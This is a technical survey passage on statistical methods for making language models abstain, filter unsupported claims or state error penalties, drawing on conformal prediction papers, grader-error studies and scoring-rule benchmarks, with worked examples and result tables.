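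Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, leave the language model as it is and add a rule for when to return its answer. In their experiments, the system handles each question in three steps:

1. The model writes one answer by always taking the most probable token, then ten more by random sampling.
2. The same model sees the question, the first answer and one of the ten, and rates how similar the two answers are on a scale from 0 to 10. The number of sampled answers rated above a fixed level is the match count.
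3. The system returns the first answer if its match count is at least λ, and abstains otherwise.

Conformal risk control sets λ to the lowest value for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ a, where W is the number of wrong answers given on n calibration questions and a is the target.

Ten comparisons per question take a lot of compute. It takes less to ask the model, in a single prompt, how many of the ten alternatives mean the same as the first answer, and to average its possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.2, "7" 0.5 and "8" 0.3, the expected match count is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. This score can take any value between 0 and 10, so it allows finer cut-offs than a whole-number count, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

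As with conformal risk control generally, the bound holds on average, and it covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the questions answered. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a simple way to strengthen it, which is to split the calibration set into three parts, find a cut-off from each, and use the strictest. If the average risk of a cut-off is at most a, the chance that its risk exceeds 2.72 · a is at most 1/2.72, or 37%. The chance that all three cut-offs exceed that limit is at most 0.37³, about 5%, so the strictest has a risk of at most 2.72 · a with 95% confidence. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% this way, the operator has to aim for an average of 1.8%. This leads to so many abstentions that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

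### What the bound cost in answers

They tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on two sets of questions. Temporal Sequences consists of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere, given their known movements. The model often answers these with a paragraph of reasoning. TriviaQA questions have short factual answers. The baseline score was the log-probability of the first answer. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is the average error rate divided by the average coverage.

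| Questions and target | Score | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
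| | Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Every row meets its target in the fourth column. Comparing samples clearly beat the log-probability on the long answers but had no advantage on the short ones.

The TriviaQA rows show how much the choice of denominator matters. With the expected match count and a 10% target, the system would abstain on 653 of 1,000 questions, answer 276 correctly and get 71 wrong. Those 71 false answers are 7% of all questions but 20% of the questions answered, which is twice the target.

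Tightening the target didn't make these answers more reliable. With a 20% target, the system abstained on 11.5% of the trivia questions, and 16.0% of its answers were wrong. With the stricter target, it abstained on more than half of the questions, and 20.5% of its answers were wrong. The test set had only 200 questions, so the increase could be due to chance. Still, the system met the stricter target by answering less often, with no sign that it was choosing better answers.

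The match count failed on TriviaQA for a related reason. It can't go above ten, and the model repeats some wrong answers in every sample. If more than 10% of all questions get a wrong answer with ten matches, the model can meet a 10% target only by abstaining on every question.

Calibration sets can be small, but there is a minimum size. With n = 10 or 15 questions and a 5% target, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5%, so the system abstains on every question. With 20 questions and no errors, 1/21 is just under the target, so the system can answer. Leaving out the added 1 and choosing the lowest cut-off with an observed error rate of at most 5% gave an average error rate of 7.9% with 10 calibration questions and the expected match count. With 3,200 questions, adding the 1 made almost no difference.

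Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also report that high-probability bounds gave nearly the same results as the average guarantee of conformal risk control, but their figures are hard to reconcile with their definitions of the bounds. On the same data, a cut-off that passes a 95% bound can't abstain less often than one chosen by conformal risk control. Yet for log-probabilities on Temporal Sequences, with 3,200 calibration puzzles and a 5% target, one of the high-probability methods abstained on 50% of the questions, while conformal risk control abstained on 61%.

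### Returning several candidates

A system can offer several alternatives instead of withholding a doubtful answer. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a set of answers by repeated sampling. The system discards a new sample if its estimated quality is below one threshold or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. After each addition, the system computes a confidence score for the whole set and stops when this score reaches another threshold or the sampling budget runs out. Learn then Test sets the thresholds using calibration prompts. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) adapts the method to a formal language and describes it as calibrated rejection sampling.

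The method guarantees that, for all but a share δ of calibration sets, the returned set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a chosen share of prompts. A set with one acceptable answer and four false ones counts toward that share. Such a set may suit a radiologist choosing among draft X-ray reports, one of the uses Quach and colleagues tested, but it is less useful to someone who asked because they didn't know the answer.

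Sampling helps only if the model sometimes produces an acceptable answer. If it does so 30% of the time on some prompt, seven independent samples have a 92% chance of including at least one. If it never does, more samples only add false answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that methods that rely on sampling can't guarantee success on a larger share of prompts than the share for which sampling produces a correct answer. If 15% of prompts never yield one within the budget, the procedure can't guarantee success on 90% of prompts and has to report that no setting works.

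### Limiting errors among the answers given

Xu and colleagues object to the denominator used in conformal abstention. They argue that because anyone can see whether the system answered, the useful figure is the probability that an answer is correct when the system gives one. Several methods target this probability directly.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select trustworthy outputs from a batch. "Alignment" here means that an output meets a stated standard, for example that a generated X-ray report agrees with an expert's. They train a model to predict whether an output meets the standard. Each new output then gets a p-value, which is small if few of the failing outputs in a calibration set scored as high:

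p = (1 + number of failing calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and ten new ones, and the target is 10%. The five best new outputs have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 failing calibration outputs scoring at or above them, so their p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10 · k/10. The fifth p-value, 0.05, equals its threshold and so passes. If the sixth is 0.09 and the rest are above 0.10, the system returns the five best outputs and withholds the other five.

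The guarantee is that, on average over batches, at most 10% of the selected outputs fail the standard. Statisticians call this average the false discovery rate. A batch with no selected outputs counts as zero, so a method can select nothing in four batches out of five, have half its selected outputs fail in the fifth, and still have a rate of 10%.

In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee and colleagues (2024) grade answers by entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another, so a correct answer need not match the reference word for word. Their method guarantees that, for all but a small share of calibration sets, at most a chosen share of the answers the model gives will fail the entailment test. Labelling entailment by hand is expensive, so one version also learns from unlabelled answers and allows for the errors this introduces.

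Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give the same kind of guarantee for any confidence score and any standard that marks answers right or wrong. The operator lists K cut-offs in advance, and the method keeps the most lenient one whose upper bound on the error rate, computed with δ/K, is within the target. If none qualifies, the method returns a notice that the target is unattainable. They report that this controlled the error rate among accepted answers for seven language models.

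The calibration doesn't change how the score ranks answers, so it can only gain coverage by using a tighter limit. Dong and Shinnou offer two limits, Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial limit. With 500 accepted answers, 20 cut-offs, a 10% target and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality allows 11 errors and the exact binomial limit allows 31. A system with 30 errors would therefore fail under the first and pass under the second. Both figures divide δ by 20, the number of cut-offs. Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order avoids that division and would raise the exact binomial limit to 38 errors. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm omits the division and tries every calibration score as a cut-off. Their proof doesn't cover that version, so an operator should follow the procedure in their text instead.

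If the cut-off is chosen without any margin, the error rate can far exceed the promised bound. Phillips and colleagues chose the most lenient cut-off whose observed error rate on calibration questions met the target. On the biomedical questions where they had found an error floor, the entropy-based scores produced error rates well above the strictest targets. A method with a valid bound would more often have flagged such targets as unattainable.

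Xu and colleagues start from coverage instead. The operator chooses what share of questions to answer, and the system answers those with the lowest uncertainty. A lower limit on accuracy then follows from Bayes' rule:

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) · P(right) / P(answered).

Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are right and the operator wants to answer half of all questions. If 400 of the 500 least uncertain answers are right, the formula gives a lower limit of 79.8% on accuracy, barely below the observed 80%. The gap is this small because the formula treats the calibration accuracy, 600/999, as the model's true accuracy. The 79.8% is a good estimate of accuracy on the answered questions, but the true value could easily be lower. The binomial lower limit at 95% confidence is about 77%.

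Xu and colleagues also propose a better confidence score. The MLP block in each layer of a language model is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. They measure how much this block contributes to the numbers that represent the text, how far it rotates them, and whether the change points in the direction that dominates the model's representations. Rotation matters because a large one can change which next token ranks first, whereas stretching a representation leaves the ranking unchanged. They use these measurements to adjust the model's confidence, on the theory that a correct answer draws more on stored knowledge. Accuracy on the questions answered averaged 75.0% over six data sets, the highest of the methods they compared.

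### The judge of correctness

Under all these guarantees, an answer counts as wrong when the grader labels it wrong. Matching exact wording is a poor test of correctness, and even requiring two answers to mean the same thing is too strict for some questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies to "Tell me a European capital".

For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as right if it contained at least half of the words in the reference answer. This agreed with their own judgement on all 100 answers they checked by hand. On Temporal Sequences, the same rule made 13 mistakes in 100, and a common measure of word overlap made 45. They therefore had Gemini rate how similar its answer was to the reference and counted a rating of 7 or more as right, which reduced the mistakes to 4.

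These hand checks can be used to correct the measured error rate. The true number of errors is at most the number the grader finds plus the number of wrong answers it passes. Conformal risk control bounds the second number, as a share of all answers, by (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%. A measured error rate of 5% on Temporal Sequences therefore guarantees only a true rate of at most 10%, on average. At 95% confidence, 4 mistakes in 100 are compatible with a rate of about 9%, so the true error rate could be as high as 14%. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes choosing the grader's threshold and the abstention cut-off together from a single calibration set, but people still have to provide correct labels for it.

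Grading errors can also make a system look worse than it is:

true error rate = labelled error rate + wrong answers labelled right − right answers labelled wrong,

with each term as a share of all questions. If a system answers every question, gets 10% wrong, and the grader flips 5% of the labels at random, 14% of the answers are labelled wrong. There are more right answers than wrong ones to mislabel, so random mistakes make the system overcautious. A grader that is systematically lenient has the opposite effect.

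Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. For each of 508 questions, a model wrote 50 queries. The system grouped the queries that returned the same result, answered with one from the largest group, and used that group's share of the 50 as its confidence score. They used conformal risk control to set the cut-off for a 10% target. As is usual, they labelled the calibration answers by comparing each one's result with that of a reference query on a single database.

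They then graded the same answers more strictly, by requiring agreement on dozens of versions of each database, each filled with different data. The error rate rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points across four models and two ways of splitting the data. For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged every distinct answer from one run without seeing the automatic labels. The experts agreed on whether an answer was right 97.9% of the time. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions for these two models, with the cut-off unchanged.

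| Model | One database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The stricter test gave too low a figure for one model and too high a figure for the other, so it is not a safe substitute for the experts. According to the experts, 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the test were wrong, and only about 37% of those that failed it were wrong.

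Many apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the correct number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert check that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query, with an interval of 12% to 23%. An AI reviewer also examined the answers that passed on one database but failed on the larger set, and classified only 26% of them as real errors. It attributed most of the others to ambiguous questions, faulty references or unrealistic test data.

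Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five other confidence scores, including two based only on token probabilities, and the reported error rate was still too low by similar amounts. After calibration, the systems still returned 61% to 95% of the answers that passed on one database and failed on many. The model was often confident in these answers, and the calibration labels gave no reason to withhold them.

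Using many databases for both the grouping and the labels helped somewhat. It brought the error rate under the strict test back below 10% for three of the four models, but these systems answered 14 to 17 percentage points fewer questions. The experts assessed two models and judged that the error rate fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, which left both above the 10% target.

The grader also affects which confidence score looks best. The four scores based on grouping queries had higher AUROCs when the databases that formed the groups also supplied the labels, in all 16 combinations of score and model. For XiYan-32B, grouping by many databases improved the AUROC by 8.3 points under the strict labels but by only 1.5 points under the experts' labels, a gain that could be due to chance. For Kwai-32B, the improvement was 9.2 points under the strict labels and 7.0 under the experts'. The same concern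 applies to conformal abstention on Temporal Sequences, where Gemini judged both the agreement among its answers and their correctness. An error in how Gemini compares two answers can raise both the confidence score and the grade, and detecting it requires labels from an independent source.

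## Removing unsupported claims from long answers

A language model's biography of a scientist may contain ten true statements and one wrong date. A system that can only give or withhold the whole answer must either include the wrong date or discard the ten true statements. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies abstention to each claim instead. Its method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims and deletes those with low confidence scores. It guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that a reference supports every remaining claim. The method of Quach and colleagues, which returns several candidate answers, can also identify phrases or sentences within them that are individually correct, again with a guarantee.

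### Choosing the cut-off

The system handles each question in four steps:

1. A language model writes an answer.
2. The model splits the answer into small, separate claims.
3. A scoring function gives every claim a confidence score.
4. The system deletes every claim whose score is not above a cut-off, and the model merges the remaining claims into a new text.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 throughout. Their most promising score measures agreement. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and checks each one against the claim. The score goes up by 1 for each answer that supports the claim, goes down by 1 for each that contradicts it, and stays the same for each that is unrelated.

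Setting the cut-off requires n calibration answers in which someone has labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. For each answer, Mohri and Hashimoto find r, the highest score of any unsupported claim. Any cut-off at or above r removes all the unsupported claims from that answer. If α is the permitted share of answers with an unsupported claim, the cut-off is the k-th smallest value of r, where

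k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose nine calibration biographies have r values of 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. The biography with r = 0 has no unsupported claims. For an 80% target, k is 8 and the cut-off is 0.72. The table applies three targets to a new biography of the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

| Claim | Score | 50% target, cut-off 0.48 | 80% target, cut-off 0.72 | 90% target, cut-off 0.91 |
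|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an English chemist | 0.97 | kept | kept | kept |
| Her X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA | 0.94 | kept | kept | kept |
| She studied at Cambridge | 0.88 | kept | kept | deleted |
| She was born in Manchester | 0.55 | kept | deleted | deleted |
| She worked in Paris after the war | 0.46 | deleted | deleted | deleted |

At the 50% target, the system keeps the false birthplace and deletes the true statement about Paris. At 80% it deletes the false birthplace, and at 90% it also deletes another true claim. A 95% target would need the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

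The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. The new biography has its own r, 0.55 here, which the operator doesn't know. If the ten biographies are exchangeable, there is at least an 80% probability that its r is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration value. In that case, every unsupported claim in the new biography falls at or below the cut-off.

The 80% applies to whole answers, so it is much stricter than requiring 80% of claims to be right. If errors were independent, each claim in a 20-claim answer would need to be right 98.9% of the time for the answer to have an 80% chance of containing no errors. But an answer with no claims left counts as a success, so the error rate can be higher among the answers that still contain claims.

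The proof also assumes that merging the claims neither adds nor removes any. A language model does the merging, so this assumption could fail. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text. When no claims remain, the model replies that it is uncertain and recommends a search engine.

### How much the filter deletes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections and labelled the claims by hand. The table gives approximate results with the agreement score.

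| Prompts | Fully supported answers before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Most of the biographies lost about half of their claims, so the system usually shortened answers rather than withholding them. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser standard that allows a fixed fraction of unsupported claims, such as 30% for biographies, but it preserved few additional claims.

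Each test used only 25 answers for calibration, and the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. With an 80% target, about one in eleven calibration sets of this size gives a cut-off that leaves fewer than 70% of future answers fully supported.

The losses can be much larger. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the agreement score to GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. With a 90% target, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. It deleted nearly all of one answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

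So many claims are removed because a few confident errors set the cut-off for every answer. In the Franklin example, the 90% target removes the claim about her time at Cambridge because one calibration biography contains an unsupported claim that scored 0.91. The agreement score has the same weakness as the match count in conformal abstention. If more than 10% of calibration answers contain an unsupported claim that the model repeats in every sample, a 90% target removes every claim. Phillips and colleagues studied such errors in short answers but leave open whether the same pattern holds in long ones.

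A better score raises the share of claims kept. Cherian and colleagues combine four scores: agreement among samples, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model gives to a one-word verdict on the claim. They adjust the weights to maximise the number of claims kept on held-out data, recomputing the cut-off each time the weights change. Because this number changes in steps, they optimise a smooth approximation of it. At the same 90% target, the combined score kept 39% of the claims instead of 24%.

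They also let the target vary by question. They use a separate part of the data to predict the strictest target that would still keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. The system then filters the answer at that level and reports the probability to the user. For the shingles question, lowering the target from 90% to 63% preserved almost the whole answer. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. This method keeps more text by accepting more errors. An answer with a reported probability of 55% has a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and the user can't tell from the report which claim it is.

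*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that results also depend on how many unsupported claims the model writes. A stronger model or relevant retrieved documents can therefore reduce deletions without any change to the calibration.

### Rare subjects

Like other guarantees that hold on average, this one allows poor results for some groups of inputs. Cherian and colleagues found this in GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, whom they grouped by page views in January 2023. With a single cut-off for everyone, filtered biographies were substantially less likely to meet the standard when the subject's page had few views and the subject was therefore likely to be rare in the training data.

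Their remedy makes the cut-off depend on features of the prompt, g(x), such as its topic or the popularity of its subject. They fit g to the calibration values of r by minimizing a penalty. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 per unit of distance when r is above g(x) and 0.1 when it is below. Raising g slightly therefore reduces the total penalty as long as more than 10% of the values lie above it. If the features only mark groups, about 90% of the values in each group end up at or below g(x). Unlike calibrating each group separately, this also works when the groups overlap, as groups based on topic and popularity do.

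The adjusted cut-off gave accurate results at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about frequently viewed subjects and fewer about rarely viewed ones, where the model was less certain. The standard here allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the scores tracked truth less well than they had for the medical answers. The guarantee still holds only on average within each group, and an exact guarantee for each prompt would require strong assumptions about the data.

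### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting one fact from a biography usually leaves the others intact, but a step in a calculation may make no sense without the step before it. Consider this solution to a word problem:

1. Six pencils cost £3, so one costs 50p.
2. Ten pencils therefore cost £5.
3. With a 10% discount, they cost £4.50.

If the system deletes step 1 because of its low score, the remaining steps are still true, but the reader can't see where the £5 comes from. Labelling also becomes ambiguous. If step 1 had wrongly put the price at 60p, step 2 would say £6, which follows from step 1 but is false. An annotator who accepts any step that follows from the previous one would label step 2 correct, and the filter could then delete step 1 but keep the false £6.

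Deletion sometimes works well in mathematics. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, leaving a correct partial solution with one term for the reader to work out. Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest returning only the first k steps of a solution. This keeps the reasoning connected, but if an early step is doubtful, everything after it is lost too.

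*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) takes a more precise approach, using a dependency graph to record which claims depend on which. A filter can then keep a step together with the steps it relies on, and can keep a separate line of reasoning when there is an error elsewhere. In a long chain, however, losing one early step can still make every later step unusable.

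Filtering can also remove context from ordinary prose. Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 for a biography of John Estes, and it listed four people with that name. The filtered answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Its claims are correct, but a reader looking for one of the others would not learn that the name is ambiguous.

### Sampling complete answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates several complete answers and chooses at random among those with high enough scores, without editing them. A language model scores each claim assuming all the earlier claims are right, and the answer's score is the product of its claim scores. For example, three claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.68. If the claim scores were accurate probabilities, this product would be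 the chance that the whole answer is right. In practice the claim scores aren't accurate, so the system needs a calibrated cut-off.

Abstaining is always one of the options, with a small fixed weight. Suppose the model writes 18 answers, each with a weight of 5, and abstaining has a weight of 10. The system chooses among the qualifying options in proportion to their weights, so

chance of an error = 5 × (qualifying answers with an error) / (10 + 5 × qualifying answers).

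| Cut-off | Qualifying answers | Of these, with an error | Chance of abstaining | Chance of an error | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 9 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In this example, a moderate cut-off makes a correct, complete answer more likely, which deleting claims can't do. If no answer qualifies, the system always abstains.

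Calibration averages the chance of an error over labelled prompts and picks the loosest cut-off that meets the target, with the usual allowance for the new prompt. Excluding a correct answer can raise the chance of an error, so calibration applies the worst-value fix for non-monotone losses to each prompt. The guarantee holds on average, and it is exact when the system chooses from a fixed number of sampled answers, as in the table. It holds only in the limit of many calibration samples per prompt when the system samples directly from the model's full distribution, restricted to high-scoring answers.

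Emmenegger and colleagues compared this sampling method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their targets on biographies. On mathematics problems, the filter left a high share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The sampling method left fewer incomplete, and when it answered, its solutions were more often complete at stricter targets.

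The results for biographies were mixed. When the sampling method returned a biography, a language model judge rated it above the filtered one, mainly because it was more complete and helpful. When abstentions counted too, the filter scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily edited biography above none. The filter deleted text across all the prompts, while the sampling method abstained more on hard prompts and returned full-length biographies for easy ones. The biographies it returned were slightly less likely than the filtered ones to be free of errors. Emmenegger and colleagues call for human evaluations, because users may not rate edited text above abstention as the judge did.

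### Supported and true

All these methods check claims against a reference, which can give a different result from checking whether they are true. Mohri and Hashimoto define a claim as supported if the reference implies it, and the reference can be anything from one document to everything a search engine can find. If the reference is a short encyclopedia entry on Rosalind Franklin that omits her years in Paris, the claim that she lived there is true but unsupported. An encyclopedia from 1990 supports the claim that the solar system has nine planets, which is false under the current definition of a planet.

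The labels determine what the guarantee means. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and sorted them into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. They counted subjective claims as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported. A filter calibrated on these labels can therefore keep an opinion and delete a true but obscure fact.

For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check its own claims against reference answers, many of which were also written by language models. In one of the four collections, physicians had written reference answers for only 201 questions. A 90% guarantee here means that GPT-3.5 finds no unsupported claim in 90% of the filtered answers. This is weaker evidence of medical accuracy than the same figure based on physicians' judgements.

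Answers with citations add another distinction, because a source can exist without supporting the claim attached to it. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, measures both kinds of failure in conversations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. For each one, a separate model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, which makes three turns. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports these error rates on the research questions:

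| Model | Cited source does not exist | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the invented sources but left many claims that their sources didn't support. A filter that only checked whether each source exists would miss most of these errors. Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these rates describe early 2026.

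More reasoning didn't reliably help. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. In a separate test with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about things that didn't exist, but they made up details about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers.

Error rates rose in later turns, except in programming. The models build on their own earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. A cut-off calibrated on opening questions may therefore miss its target on follow-up questions. Calibrating on whole conversations would include these repeated errors, but annotators would have to check the claims in every turn.

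## Scoring rules that state the price of an error

Cut-offs and filters deal with a model's guesses after it has made them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examine why models still guess after so much training against it. Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extends their 2025 preprint and argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. They propose changing the scoring and stating the penalty for an error in the prompt.

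### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a randomly guessed birthday has p = 1/365, so the highest-scoring policy never abstains. In Chow's terms, these tests set the penalty for rejecting at 1, the same as the penalty for an error.

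Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The score in the last column deducts 1 point for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score per 100 questions, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

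o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. When both models were prompted never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, but only about one in ten of these extra answers was right. The accuracy ranking had therefore penalised GPT-5-mini for abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

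To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that four popular leaderboards featured in mid-2025. The 2025 preprint lists them:

| Benchmarks | How they grade | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Agreement with a reference answer | None |
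| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or agreement with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Whether the text follows its instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software patch passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench can favour guessing because its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but a 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

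The review covers only the most visible tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of others, some of which give credit for "I don't know". There are also specialised hallucination tests, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another would change little as long as the headline scores reward guessing.

### Chow's rule in a prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell from it how errors and abstentions are scored. In their version, a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if p > t. A model that is 80% sure should answer when t is 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9.

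This is Chow's rule. If the loss is 1 minus the points earned, a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 1 − t, so the reject cost is d = 1 − t. Chow's rule is to answer when the best label has a probability of at least 1 − d, which is t. Kalai and colleagues cite Chow's 1970 paper as a source of the classic approach of penalising errors.

A penalty for errors creates the same incentive. Subtract t from all three scores and divide by 1 − t, which changes the scale but not the best decision. A right answer now earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −L, where

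L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Chow's reject cost d | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above two-thirds.

Exams have used such penalties for decades, including earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, and state the rule in the instructions. Tests of language models that penalised errors had mostly left the penalty out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it, and doing so in established benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model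 can guess freely at t = 0 and abstain often at t = 0.9. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it from the model's answers and abstentions at different thresholds, without asking for a numerical confidence.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule in the prompt. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The third column below shows the share of wrong answers, calculated as the difference between the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

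| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who wants to rank high on accuracy has a reason not to use it.

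With the rule in the prompt, the safeguard raised every model's score at all four thresholds tested (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9). Abstaining is pointless at t = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check there with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The gain at t = 0 therefore comes from a second attempt and is not evidence about abstention.

The models responded to the stated rule. Without the safeguard, stating a threshold of 0.5 raised GPT-5's score at the matching penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

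The four models didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below t. If it had answered only when its chance of being right exceeded t, that accuracy would have been above t. The models must therefore have overestimated their chances, failed to apply the threshold, or both.

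### Naming the reply and stating the threshold

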